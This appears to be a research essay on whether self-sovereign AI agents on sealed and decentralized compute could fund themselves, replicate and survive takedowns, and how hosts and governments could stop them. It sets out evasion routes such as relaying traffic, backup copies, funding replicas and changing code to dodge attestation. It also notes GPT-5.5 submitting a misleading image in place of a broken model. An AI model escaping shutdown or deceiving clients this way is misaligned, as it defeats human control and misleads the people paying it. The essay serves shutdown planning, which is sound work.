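Phala has specialized in sealed machines for longer. Nguyen reports in *Phala Launches GPU TEE on Phala Cloud for Confidential AI Model Deployment* that Phala's 2026 service runs open-weight models such as Qwen, Llama 3 and DeepSeek on H100s and H200s. An agent can also buy its model's output from a service that uses sealed hardware. Allen and colleagues list several, including NEAR AI Cloud, RedPill, Tinfoil, Venice and Chutes.

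This creates a conflict between two premises behind the idea of an unstoppable agent. An agent has the most hosts to choose from if it accepts ordinary machines, where an administrator can read its memory. Requiring sealed machines keeps hosts from seeing what it is doing but leaves it far fewer machines to run on.

### Can the person who launched it still end it?

Hu and Rong's claim that even the deployer can't end a sealed agent is true only of some agents. The deployer may have no copy of the agent's keys and no way to change its software, but only if people deliberately gave up those powers. The usual settings leave some of them in place.

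On Phala, each application has a contract that lists the software allowed to run under its name and the machines allowed to host it. Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* states that the contract initially belongs to the wallet that deployed it. The deployer can therefore approve a harmless replacement or remove the agent's software from the list. The deployer gives up this power by transferring ownership of the contract, perhaps to another contract that nobody controls.

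The deployer may also still be the customer renting the hardware, and the customer can end the lease even if the agent's memory is encrypted. A deployer has lost control only if the agent or someone else has taken over both the rental account and the list of approved software.

Even then, the deployer can ask the host to end the agent, as any outsider could. dstack can also run on Google's and Amazon's clouds, where the agent would be as hidden from administrators as it is at Phala, but Google or Amazon alone could delete the machine. The key service could also block the agent from restarting. The deployer can't force the host, the cloud company or the key service to act, but does know what software the agent started with and probably where it started, which could help locate the agent.

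### Which machine to switch off

The main obstacle to stopping a sealed agent is that the host may not know which of its workloads is the agent. Hu and Rong write that a host "literally cannot know" what it is computing. Suppose a host has 32 sealed workloads from strangers and receives a credible report that one of them is breaking into banks. The host could stop it by ending all 32, but the other 31 customers would lose their service and the host would lose their rent.

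A host usually knows more than Hu and Rong suggest. An Akash customer still has to send the host a manifest, which in Osuri's example lists Ollama, a common tool for running models, and the model to download. The hardware hides the user's prompts and the model's responses, but the host can tell that the machine is running a small language model. A malicious agent's manifest might reveal less, because a program can download more software after it starts.

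Network traffic is probably the best clue to which workload is running the agent. The host can see which internet addresses a workload contacts, when, and how much data it sends, even if encryption hides the content. If a bank reports an attack at 3:12 a.m., the host can check which of the 32 workloads was connected to the bank then. This doesn't work if the agent sent its traffic through other servers. At Phala, outside connections pass through a gateway, whose operator may see similar patterns.

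If the traffic is inconclusive but the attack continues, the host could pause half of the workloads and see whether the attack stops. Five rounds of halving would narrow 32 workloads to one. Most customers would have only short interruptions. The method fails if the agent acts rarely, or if a backup on another host takes over during the pause.

Payments and timing can also help identify an agent that has moved to a new host. The Akash blockchain records which account rented a machine, when, and at what price. If a workload appeared ten minutes after another host removed an agent, and used the same unusual combination of processors and memory, it would be reasonable to suspect that it was the same agent.

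Attestation can expose an agent. Phala's lists of approved software are public, so an investigator who had the agent's exact code could compute its hash and look for a contract that approves it. That contract also lists the identities of machines allowed to host the application, which could reveal where the agent might go next. But a trivial change to the code gives it a new hash, and the investigator would still have to work out who owns each machine.

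Akash gives investigators less information. Only the customer who holds the lease can request the attestation report through the host's system, and Akash Network's *Confidential Compute* notes that the customer can switch off the component that produces it. A host could refuse customers who don't share their reports, but it would lose business to hosts that don't require them.

Recent attacks contradict Osuri's description of sealed memory as inaccessible even to people with physical access to the machine. According to Allen and colleagues, current server designs gave up some physical protection for speed and capacity, and the TEE.Fail attack showed that someone who attaches equipment to a server's memory can exploit the weaker protection.

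This weakens Hu and Rong's argument, because a determined host, or police who had seized a running server, might be able to identify the agent and even take its wallet key. But a dishonest host could use the same weakness to copy the agent, making it harder to stop. Attackers who obtained the keys that sign attestations could also forge reports, so nobody could rely on attestation to show that an agent was safe.

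Allen and colleagues also note that a chipmaker working with a spy agency could produce valid attestations for a fake sealed machine. The fake machine wouldn't reveal the contents of a real one that was already running, but an agent that moved to the fake machine might hand over its keys.

### Proving that an agent can be stopped

Attestation can also support shutdown. Suppose a developer publishes an agent's code, including a function that shuts the agent down on a signed order from a named group. Anyone can inspect the code and compute its hash. If the running agent's attestation contains the same hash, the developer hasn't secretly removed the function. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's safeguards in general, and *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) argues that a trusted agent's actions should be supervised and attributable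 by design.

Builders who want users to trust an agent without trusting its developer might accept such a function more readily than an ordinary kill switch. They could show exactly who can use the function, that it requires several signatures, and that it can't empty the agent's wallet. Users wouldn't have to trust the signers with their money, though they would still have to trust them not to stop the agent for bad reasons.

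A developer who doesn't want to publish the code could have it inspected privately instead. Allen and colleagues describe a system in which a language model inspects the code inside a sealed machine and issues a verdict linked to the code's hash, so outsiders learn the verdict without seeing the code. The reliability of these verdicts is an open question, because someone could write code that passes the inspection but hides a way around the stop function.

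Even a genuine stop function may fail, because the host controls the network connection and could block the stop order to keep a profitable agent running. A safer design would let the agent run only while it keeps receiving fresh, signed permission, so that blocking the messages would stop it.

A host could also interrupt a sealed program and restart it from an earlier saved state. If the stop order arrived after that save, the restarted agent would have no record of it. Recording the order on a blockchain and making the agent check there whenever it starts could solve this, but Allen and colleagues cite research showing that systems often connect to the blockchain incorrectly.

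An attested stop function is useful only if someone requires it. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes a payment system that can check an agent's attestation before accepting its actions. The check is meant to keep a modified agent from posing as the original, but it could also reject agents without a stop function. This would work only if the people who control the list of approved software could not approve a version without the function, or at least could not do so quickly and in secret.

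A key service could enforce the same rule by giving the agent's wallet key only to software that includes the function. Anyone with the code could still remove the function and run the modified copy on another machine, but that copy could not get the wallet key, so it would start without the original agent's money.

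## Whether an agent could pay its way and outlast takedowns

An agent that rents machines has to keep paying for them and, if it loses one, start again somewhere else. Qu and colleagues, computer scientists in Singapore and Berkeley, turned these two needs into conditions that can be checked with numbers in an April 2026 paper on "self-sovereign agents", which keep themselves running without human help. They don't recommend building such agents and think no complete one exists yet.

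### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues describe a self-sovereign agent as having four properties. It works without people supervising it in real time. It obtains and spends enough money to keep going without a fixed sponsor. It can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down. It also changes its methods when its surroundings change. They assume that a developer sets the agent's goal, such as survival or steady income, and that the agent changes only how it pursues that goal.

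Their four levels add these properties one at a time:

- At level 1, an agent can use tools and finish long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts and computing power and can easily stop it.
- At level 2, the agent holds its own money and covers its own costs. It still depends on one host or account, so losing that can disable it no matter how rich it is.
- At level 3, it sets up copies on new machines, complete with keys and memory, and treats any one machine as disposable.
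- At level 4, it also rewrites its own strategies and code, tests the changes and reverses those that fail.

Real agents may not follow this order. AkashGuard, the hackathon tool that replaces failed deployments, already does part of what level 3 requires, but with its user's money. An agent that spreads through hacked computers could reach level 3 without earning anything.

### What an agent would have to earn

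The earning condition is that the agent's expected revenue, E[R], at least covers its operating costs over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_server + C_fees + C_retries

The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting a server and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work.

An agent's total cost depends mostly on whether it runs its own model. A server with eight H100s can hold a model of about a trillion parameters, such as Amazon's Ergo. At $2.35 an hour per H100, the one-year contract price that SemiAnalysis reported for March 2026, the server costs about $451 a day, or $165,000 a year. All of Akash's lease revenue in early 2026 would have paid for about six such servers.

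Few agents could get that price, since it requires a year's commitment. Short-term rental would suit an agent that may have to move suddenly, but SemiAnalysis found it sold out for every type of GPU. In late 2026, Akash Network put the cost of an H100 at about $1,966 for a 720-hour month, or $2.73 an hour. An agent could save a third by running only 16 hours a day, because Akash stops charging when a deployment stops. But it would have to find an available server and reload its model every day.

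Buying inference is far cheaper. Using two million tokens a day with Kimi K3.1 Pro, half input and half output, costs $12. An average Akash lease to run the agent's controlling software would add about $5.

| Setup | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, one-year contract, March 2026 | $451 | $165,000 |
| Eight H100s on Akash, late 2026 | $524 | $191,000 |
| Eight H100s on Akash, 16 hours a day | $349 | $128,000 |
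| Eight A100s (an older model) on Akash | $286 | $104,000 |
| Bought inference and a small lease | $17 | $6,100 |

Busy agents can use far more than two million tokens a day. SemiAnalysis reports that it used billions of tokens in one week at about $5 per million, or at least $10,000 for the whole company. Qu and colleagues cite a lower figure from the AI company MiniMax, whose M2.5 model can reportedly be run for about a dollar an hour. An agent can do well on a test of its abilities and still lose money on every job, and Qu and colleagues say no comprehensive benchmark measures both what agents earn and what they spend.

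An agent also needs sellers who will take its money. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that today's agents rely on a person who holds the legal identity, bank account or secret keys. Cryptocurrency removes part of this dependence, and some sellers accept it, including OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models.

### The race between copying and removal

The copying condition is that new copies start faster than old ones disappear. Qu and colleagues write it as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, but they don't calculate how likely an agent is to survive when it holds. The birth-and-death process, a standard population model, can give that probability because it includes chance, unlike Crawley and Tanaka's model, which tracks averages.

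Suppose each copy starts 0.2 new copies a day on average, and defenders remove copies at a rate of 0.1 a day. The population then doubles about once a week on average. But defenders may find a lone copy before it has made another. The next thing to happen to any copy is a removal with probability 1/3 or a copying with probability 2/3. After a copying there are two copies, and the line dies out only if the descendants of both do. If *q* is the chance that a line starting from one copy dies out, then:

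q = 1/3 + (2/3)q²

This equation has two solutions, 0.5 and 1, and the smaller one applies whenever copying is faster than removal. So half of all lines that start from one copy die out, even though the copying condition holds. A line that starts from ten copies dies out only if all ten branches do, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

In general, *q* is the removal rate divided by the copying rate. If defenders raised the removal rate from 0.1 to 0.15 a day, the chance that a line dies out would rise from 50% to 75% if it started from one copy, and from 0.1% to 5.6% if it started from ten. For a line that had reached a hundred copies, the chance would be practically zero at either rate. Defenders therefore gain the most by acting while there are only a few copies.

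If copies are removed faster than they are made, the line always dies out. With the two rates swapped, ten copies have a 50% chance of all being gone within three weeks. If the rates are equal, the line still dies out, but that may take a very long time.

The two conditions are connected because an agent can pay for new copies only with money left over after its own bills. Suppose an agent that costs $17 a day to run gives each new copy enough money to run for 30 days, about $500. To start 0.2 copies a day, it needs a surplus of $100 a day, so it has to earn about seven times its running costs. An agent that only breaks even can't afford any copies, so removals will eventually eliminate it. An agent could give each copy less money, but the copy would then have to start earning sooner. By the same calculation, an agent that runs its own model on eight H100s needs a surplus of about $2,700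 a day.

How easily an agent can be shut down also depends on who controls its money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy has its own wallet, all copies share one with the developer, or each copy keeps a private wallet and pays the developer a kind of tax. With a shared wallet, the developer can cut off every copy's funds at once by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, so early self-copying agents may be easier to stop than later ones.

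### What the simple race leaves out

The birth-and-death model treats each removal as a separate event, but a single decision can remove many copies. At the rates above, a population grows about 7.4-fold in 20 days. If one action every 20 days removes 90% of copies, the population ends each cycle at about 74% of its size at the start of that cycle. It shrinks toward zero even though copying is twice as fast as ordinary removal.

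A single action might remove every copy of an agent, such as a marketplace closing an account that many copies share or a token issuer freezing their common wallet. Even if the chance of this were only 1% each day, the agent and its copies would have less than a 3% chance of surviving a year. An agent can reduce this risk by using several networks, models and wallets, but it would have to pay for and maintain each one.

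The simple model also assumes that there is always another host. If copying instead slows in proportion to the share of places already taken, then at the same rates the population levels off at about half the places. If each of the 130 GPUs idle on Akash in June could hold one copy of an agent with a small model, there would be about 65 copies, and chance alone would almost never wipe them out.

Agents that run on large models do much worse. The same GPUs had room for at most seven copies of K3.1 Pro. Under that limit, a line of copies would last 81 days on average, even if it started with all seven. An agent that needs a leading model and stays on a small network could die out by chance, even if defenders never remove copies faster than it makes them.

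Defenders may also improve with practice. Suppose hosts share what they learn, and the removal rate rises from 0.1 by 0.01 each day. It overtakes the copying rate after ten days. Ten copies would grow to about 16 on average, fall back to ten by day 20 and drop below one by day 34.

The agent may also learn, which is the purpose of level 4. But Qu and colleagues note that an agent's attempts to improve itself can make it worse at things it used to do well. If every copy installed the same bad update, they could all fail together.

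These rates are made up for illustration. Real removal rates would depend on whether hosts can identify the agent, and the rate for a well-hidden agent might be close to zero.

### What agents can earn from freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work well enough for a client to accept it. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and paid $200, and the average payment was $632.60. Human judges compare the agent's work with what the freelancer delivered.

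When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier score of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted testing. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects.

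These results allow a rough test of the earning condition. The table multiplies each agent's success rate by the average pay and compares the result with the most the agent could spend on one project.

| Agent | Success rate | Expected pay per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
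| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

The 2026 agents look close to breaking even. They may do slightly better than the table shows, because they didn't always spend up to the limit. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 each time, it would break even at a success rate of about 24%.

Other assumptions in this calculation are too generous. One is that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. At the median pay of $200, Fable 5 would earn an average of only $32 per attempt. The index also excludes work that involves dealing directly with clients, but a real freelancer has to find clients, win the job and get paid. After a few dozen failed projects, bad reviews might leave an agent with no clients.

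But a dishonest agent might collect more than its success rate implies. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator and submitted it, though its actual 3D model was malformed. A client who didn't open the 3D model might have paid.

Newer models are probably better at this work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. AI had failed every task in a smaller attempt that February, but Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra now met 65% of the grading criteria on average. However, clients don't usually pay in proportion to how much of a job is done.

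All the top scorers on the index are closed models, so an agent that used one to earn money would be fairly easy to cut off. K3.1 Pro is not far behind and may be good enough to replace them, but the leaderboard lists no open-weight models.

### Shops run by AI

In several trials, most of them run by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, agents have run whole businesses with real money. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. The agents were bad at long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

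The best results come from Project Vend, in which a Claude-based agent called Claudius sold goods to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared as it improved the setup, for example by giving Claudius software to keep track of customers. Claudius eventually had vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The project shows that an agent can run a small shop at a profit, at least with friendly customers and a helpful owner. A similar machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked its agent into giving everything away.

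Andon Labs' larger businesses have done badly. In April 2026 its founders gave an agent named Luna $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found that $60,000 was left by September and that revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens. When the reporter tried to buy an Olipop soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. One clerk felt "almost like I'm running the store", and people still had to approve Luna's decisions.

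A Stockholm café managed by an agent called Mona had taken in about $5,700 by May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs. The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

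An agent hiding on a decentralized network wouldn't have a café's rent or wages to pay. People also take on the legal obligations at these businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, not the AI, formally employs the workers at the San Francisco shop. But the token bills are relevant to any agent, and Mona would have failed the earning condition on many days even if the coffee, staff and building had been free.

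Online publishing has much lower costs. Qu and colleagues mention a developer whose agent published over 2,000 blog posts and reportedly earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, more than the $17 a day for the cheapest setup in the cost table. But the figure is one person's report of one week, and the income came through a platform that could stop paying.

### Agents that live on other people's money

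The best-known agents with money of their own mostly got it from gifts, fans or speculators.

| Agent | Who paid | What it depended on | Who could stop it | Is it still running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Marc Andreessen and buyers of a fan-made token | An account on X | X could silence it, and its creator could probably switch it off | In the news in October 2025, later status unknown |
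| Freysa | Players of a game | Its developers' game and a prize fund | Probably its developers | First game ended in November 2024, later status unknown |
| Spore.fun agents | Buyers of each agent's token | Token markets and Phala's sealed machines | Hosts, though reportedly not the developers | Unknown |
| Agents launched through Akash Agents | The user | The user's Akash and AkashML accounts | The user, the host or AkashML | Unknown |

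Truth Terminal began as a performance art experiment by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey. Hu and Rong describe Andreessen's $50,000 in Bitcoin as an investment that the agent itself requested. That sum would run an agent for about eight years at $17 a day, or for 95 days at $524 a day, the price of eight H100s on Akash.

Whether an agent earned its money makes little difference to how hard it is to shut down. An agent with eight years of savings can outlast most investigations without any income. A donor could support one indefinitely with a fund of about $153,000, which would pay $6,100 a year at a 4% annual return. The wealthy enthusiasts whom Dean Ball describes could afford that. Evidence that agents can't yet earn enough to support themselves therefore doesn't show that they would run out of money.

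Freysa came closest to selling something. Players paid for each message they sent to try to persuade the agent to release its prize fund, and most of their fees went into the fund. The game made money because it was new and entertaining, so its income is a poor guide to what an ordinary agent could earn. The fund was also a prize for the players, not a reserve for Freysa's computing bills. Even if the fund was out of everyone's reach, Freysa still depended on people to keep it online.

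Spore.fun's agents depend on speculation from the start because, according to Hu and Rong, the market for their tokens keeps them running. Qu and colleagues consider agents like these fragile because they mostly have one source of income, which a platform could cut off by changing its policies. The token market can also shut an agent down, since one Spore.fun developer tied a kill switch to the token's value.

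Akash Agents is probably the most typical case. The user supplies the access keys and pays the bills, so the agents are at level 1 of Qu and colleagues' scheme even though they run on a decentralized network. Javed doesn't report how many people have launched such agents.

None of the four clearly shows that an agent could both pay its way and outlast takedowns. Truth Terminal had money, but nothing suggests that it could copy itself. Spore.fun's agents can create new agents, but they rely on people continuing to buy tokens. The agents on Akash can move to another host quickly if the user wants them to, but they run on the user's money.

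### Is paying its way too hard for an agent?

Qu and colleagues accept that an agent's costs may exceed what it can earn, at least for now, and think this helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists. But they argue that an agent only needs to be profitable in one narrow field, or now and then. They expect more kinds of work to become profitable as models become more efficient and computing gets cheaper. They conclude that economic difficulty may delay such agents but doesn't make them impossible.

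When the Remote Labor Index came out, agents' few successes were mostly in areas such as sound effects, logos and report writing. An agent that accepted only the jobs it was good at would do better than its average score, but it would have to know which jobs those were. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to grade the projects, which overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. An agent that misjudged its own work as badly would accept many jobs it couldn't finish.

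An agent could also plausibly work only now and then, since it costs almost nothing while asleep. But something has to wake it, and that also needs a machine and money.

It is less certain that costs will fall, since H100 prices rose sharply in early 2026. The most successful model on the index, Fable 5, also needed the largest budget because its tokens cost more. Cheaper models should eventually do the same work, but the people who run agents openly will have them too.

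That competition may be the biggest problem for an agent trying to support itself. A company can run the same model, sign contracts and buy computing power in bulk. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to push down pay for standard digital tasks, and the agents' own income would fall too. They might still cover their costs but would have little left to pay for copies of themselves.

An agent that commits crimes doesn't face the same competition from honest companies. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent built to maximize revenue might discover that spam, phishing or other illegal work pays much better than honest jobs, even if its developer never intended this. They think training a model to respect the law would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out. The freelance tests and the shop trials don't measure criminal income, so they may greatly underestimate what an agent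 could earn. But victims complain, and their complaints give hosts, token issuers and the police a reason to look for the agent, which could make it harder for its copies to survive.

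## What authorities can do when no single operator can

When an agent robs or hacks people, its victims will expect the police or a regulator to stop it, even if dozens of hosts in several countries are running copies of it. Governments have faced similar problems with criminal software, and some of their methods could also work on agents.

### Six steps, from monitoring to cutting the power

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, describe six steps that people could take against an AI system that has escaped its operator's control, from the most precise to the crudest:

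1. The developer or operator notices the problem through monitoring. This fails if the system hides what it is doing or nobody is watching closely.
2. The developer or cloud company disconnects the system and revokes its credentials. The system may have other accounts that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model, which doesn't affect copies on machines the developer doesn't control.
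4. The data center's operator shuts down the facility. An operator may be unwilling or impossible to reach, and a court order takes time.
5. The authorities force network companies to cut the facility off. They would have to reach many companies, and a single missed connection could be enough for the system.
6. A utility or the government cuts the power. Backup generators may keep the machines running, or the system may be using computers abroad.

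The Brown University paper finds that American officials currently couldn't complete the last step both quickly and legally. In two recent cases, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. If companies don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues expect going to court to be the realistic option.

They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data center space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, creates new credentials for itself and gives the firm false logs. The first three steps fail, but the authorities can still find the data center and cut its power.

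An agent on a decentralized network may not run in any single building. In a footnote, Colgan and colleagues warn that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Their scenarios assume the agent can't do this. A new lease on Akash can take less than five minutes, so an agent with money, a backup and a willing host would not fit that assumption. The paper also covers only American authorities and leaves out international coordination.

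### One agent on 40 hosts

Suppose an agent has copies on 40 hosts, 25 in the United States and 15 in six other countries, and each copy runs a small open-weight model. The table applies the six steps to this case. The times are rough estimates, since nobody has tried this.

| Step | Whom to ask | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Victims, and hosts that notice strange traffic | Days or weeks |
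| Revoking credentials | Every email, messaging or payment company the agent uses | Minutes to days for each |
| Shutting down the model | Nobody, because the weights are public | – |
| Shutting down the machines | 40 hosts, or fewer if some rent from the same cloud company | Minutes for a willing host, days or weeks for an American court order, often months abroad |
| Cutting network connections | The data center or internet provider behind each machine | Days if they cooperate, much longer if they don't |
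| Cutting the power | Utilities in seven countries | Too long to be useful |

Asking 40 hosts to stop a workload isn't much work if the authorities know who the hosts are. Akash's public blockchain lists every lease, so if the agent rented all the machines through one account, investigators could look up that account's leases. If it used 40 accounts, they would first have to link the accounts to each other.

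The hosts who refuse or don't answer are the main difficulty. If 36 of the 40 hosts complied within a day, four copies would remain. At the copying rate of 0.2 a day from the earlier example, those four would become 40 again in about 12 days on average. An American court might issue an order in that time, but a formal request to a foreign government for help probably wouldn't produce one. The authorities would therefore do best to contact all the hosts at the same time, before the agent can respond to the first losses.

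Cutting the power to a house would shut down a computer there, since houses usually have no backup generator. But an official who knew the address could go there in person instead.

### Nuclear pulses and a global internet shutdown

If an agent had spread so widely that nobody could list its machines, a government might consider measures that affect whole regions. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organization RAND, assesses three of them. The paper covers only an AI that threatens human well-being on a large scale and the survival of the US government, and only options the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

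Authorities could detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. At its peak, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and data centers may be similarly well shielded. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. The pulses could cripple the power grid, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack and strike back.

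Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to get the largest network companies to withdraw the routes they announce to each other, but many are based abroad. It might have more success with the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run the system's root servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an agent could get around this by storing the numerical addresses. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean cutting off more than 1,000 exchange points and around 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines.

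Vermeer points out that an internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it, and they would have to coordinate without the internet. On Akash, a shutdown could also disable the mechanism that stops copies when their money runs out. The computers that maintain Akash's blockchain need the internet to agree on new blocks. Without new blocks, nobody could open a lease, but escrow accounts would also stop paying out, so hosts would have to switch off running copies by hand.

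The third option is to fight the AI with specialized AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Hunter-killer programs would find and delete it. Nobody has built either, and people might lose control of them too.

On a small rental network, authorities could deny an agent computing power much more simply, by renting all the idle machines. Akash had 130 idle GPUs in June. Even if each rented for $2.73 an hour, Akash's late-2026 price for an H100, renting them all would cost about $8,500 a day. This wouldn't remove existing copies of the agent, but any copy that needed a GPU and lost its host would have nowhere on Akash to restart. It would work only for a while, because steady demand would attract new hosts, and it would do little about agents that need only ordinary processors.

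Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work reliably against an AI that had spread around the world, and that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis. All three options would be far too destructive or speculative to use against one agent on 40 hosts.

### A rehearsal with officials

RAND also ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, starting in spring 2025. Each time, 11 to 14 current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers for two hours (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The second half is set a week later, when the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have spread through computer systems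 worldwide.

All four groups of participants wanted to shut down the infected or most vulnerable systems and leave the rest running. They thought the government would be bad at this. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether the companies that built them could coordinate to switch them off. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines.

The groups also disagreed about what to do while they didn't know who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They didn't think the United States could do both.

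Decentralized networks could worsen confusion about who is behind an attack. An attack from a rented machine appears to come from the host's address, whether the customer is a foreign government, a criminal or the agent itself. An agent attacking from a host in China might be mistaken for a Chinese operation.

The exercises record what people said in a discussion, so they don't measure what the government could do. The scenario was also far worse than anything that has happened. Still, experienced officials took part, and Smith and colleagues report that participants saw no existing plan for finding the compromised systems and shutting them down. The Brown paper similarly criticizes current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and saying too little about how to do it.

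### What worked against botnets and Tornado Cash

Police have more experience with botnets, which are networks of hacked computers that criminals control remotely. Many botnets stop working when police seize the servers that send them instructions. The operators of Glupteba, a botnet of about a million Windows computers, prepared for this by hiding the addresses of replacement servers in Bitcoin transactions, where infected computers could look up the addresses and nobody could delete them.

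In December 2021 Google sued two Russians it accused of running the Glupteba botnet, and worked with hosting companies to take down its servers. Google later reported that the number of infected computers had fallen by 78%. But the security company Nozomi Networks found a new campaign that began in June 2022, with far more hidden servers than before. Nozomi traced the botnet partly by reading the same Bitcoin transactions that it used. The blockchain made Glupteba hard to cut off but also easier to trace, and Akash's public lease records might make an agent easier to trace too.

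Kelihos, a botnet that sent spam, didn't need a fixed set of servers because its infected computers passed instructions to each other. Security companies disrupted it in 2011, 2012 and 2013, and a new version appeared each time. In April 2017 Spanish police arrested its operator, Peter Levashov, while the FBI redirected the infected computers to servers under its own control. Kelihos didn't come back, probably because of the arrest, since the technical part of the operation resembled the earlier attempts.

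The FBI's warrant relied on a 2016 change to federal court rules that lets one judge authorize remote searches of hacked computers in many parts of the country. That power may not cover an agent on rented machines, because the owners allowed it to run there. Another part of the same rule applies when somebody has used technology to conceal a computer's location, which might fit an agent that hides behind relay servers.

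Tornado Cash had no servers to seize or hacked computers to clean up. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, making it illegal for Americans to use. Its website went down, GitHub removed its code, and companies that connect wallets to Ethereum blocked requests to it. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, froze the USDC in the sanctioned addresses. Use fell sharply, but its contracts kept running, and people who knew how could still reach them directly.

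In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because sanctions law lets the government block property and a contract nobody can own or control isn't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Prosecutors had more success with the developers. Pertsev was convicted in the Netherlands, and in August 2025 a New York jury convicted another co-founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

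In these cases, seizing servers worked quickly, but the effect often didn't last. Arresting the operator could end a botnet, because nobody was left to rebuild it. Pressure on surrounding services, such as websites and token issuers, made Tornado Cash much harder to use but didn't stop it.

### Why an agent is a different target

An agent that needs large GPUs is much easier to deprive of machines than any of these programs. Glupteba could run on an old laptop, and every computer on the Ethereum network can execute Tornado Cash. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 18 H100s, and the few people who own that many have leases, power bills and suppliers that investigators can trace. The appeals court's reasoning wouldn't protect an agent's hosts, because their machines are clearly property.

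An agent is more comparable to a botnet if it runs a small model on one gaming graphics card, or if it rents an ordinary processor and buys its model's output elsewhere. Even then, a paying agent has an advantage over a botnet because its hosts earn money from it.

Arrests may also work less well against AI agents. They stopped the Kelihos botnet because it depended on a person to write new versions and recruit new computers. If an agent has no operator, or can do this work itself, there may be nobody whose arrest would stop it. Police could still arrest people who deliberately help it, such as a host who ignores a court order or a donor who keeps it funded.

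### What the law allows in late 2026

Governments and researchers have proposed several ways to make agents on rented machines easier to stop. The table shows their legal status in early December 2026 and whether they would apply to a host on a network like Akash.

| Measure | Legal status | Would it reach a host on Akash? |
|---|---|---|
| US government shutdown orders | Bill in a House committee | No, it covers only very large AI businesses |
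| Identity checks for cloud customers | US rule proposed in 2024, apparently never finalized | Probably, if the host is American |
| Export licenses for chips that serve large Chinese customers remotely | In force in the US since 19 November 2026 | Not at Akash's current size |
| Registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal for an international agreement | Only the largest hosts |
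| Duty to act on reports of illegal content | In force in the EU, no general equivalent in the US | Yes, if it serves customers in the EU |
| Shared blocklists | Voluntary | Only if it adopts the list |
| Freezing dollar-backed tokens | Issuers already do this under court orders and sanctions | No, it affects the customer's money |

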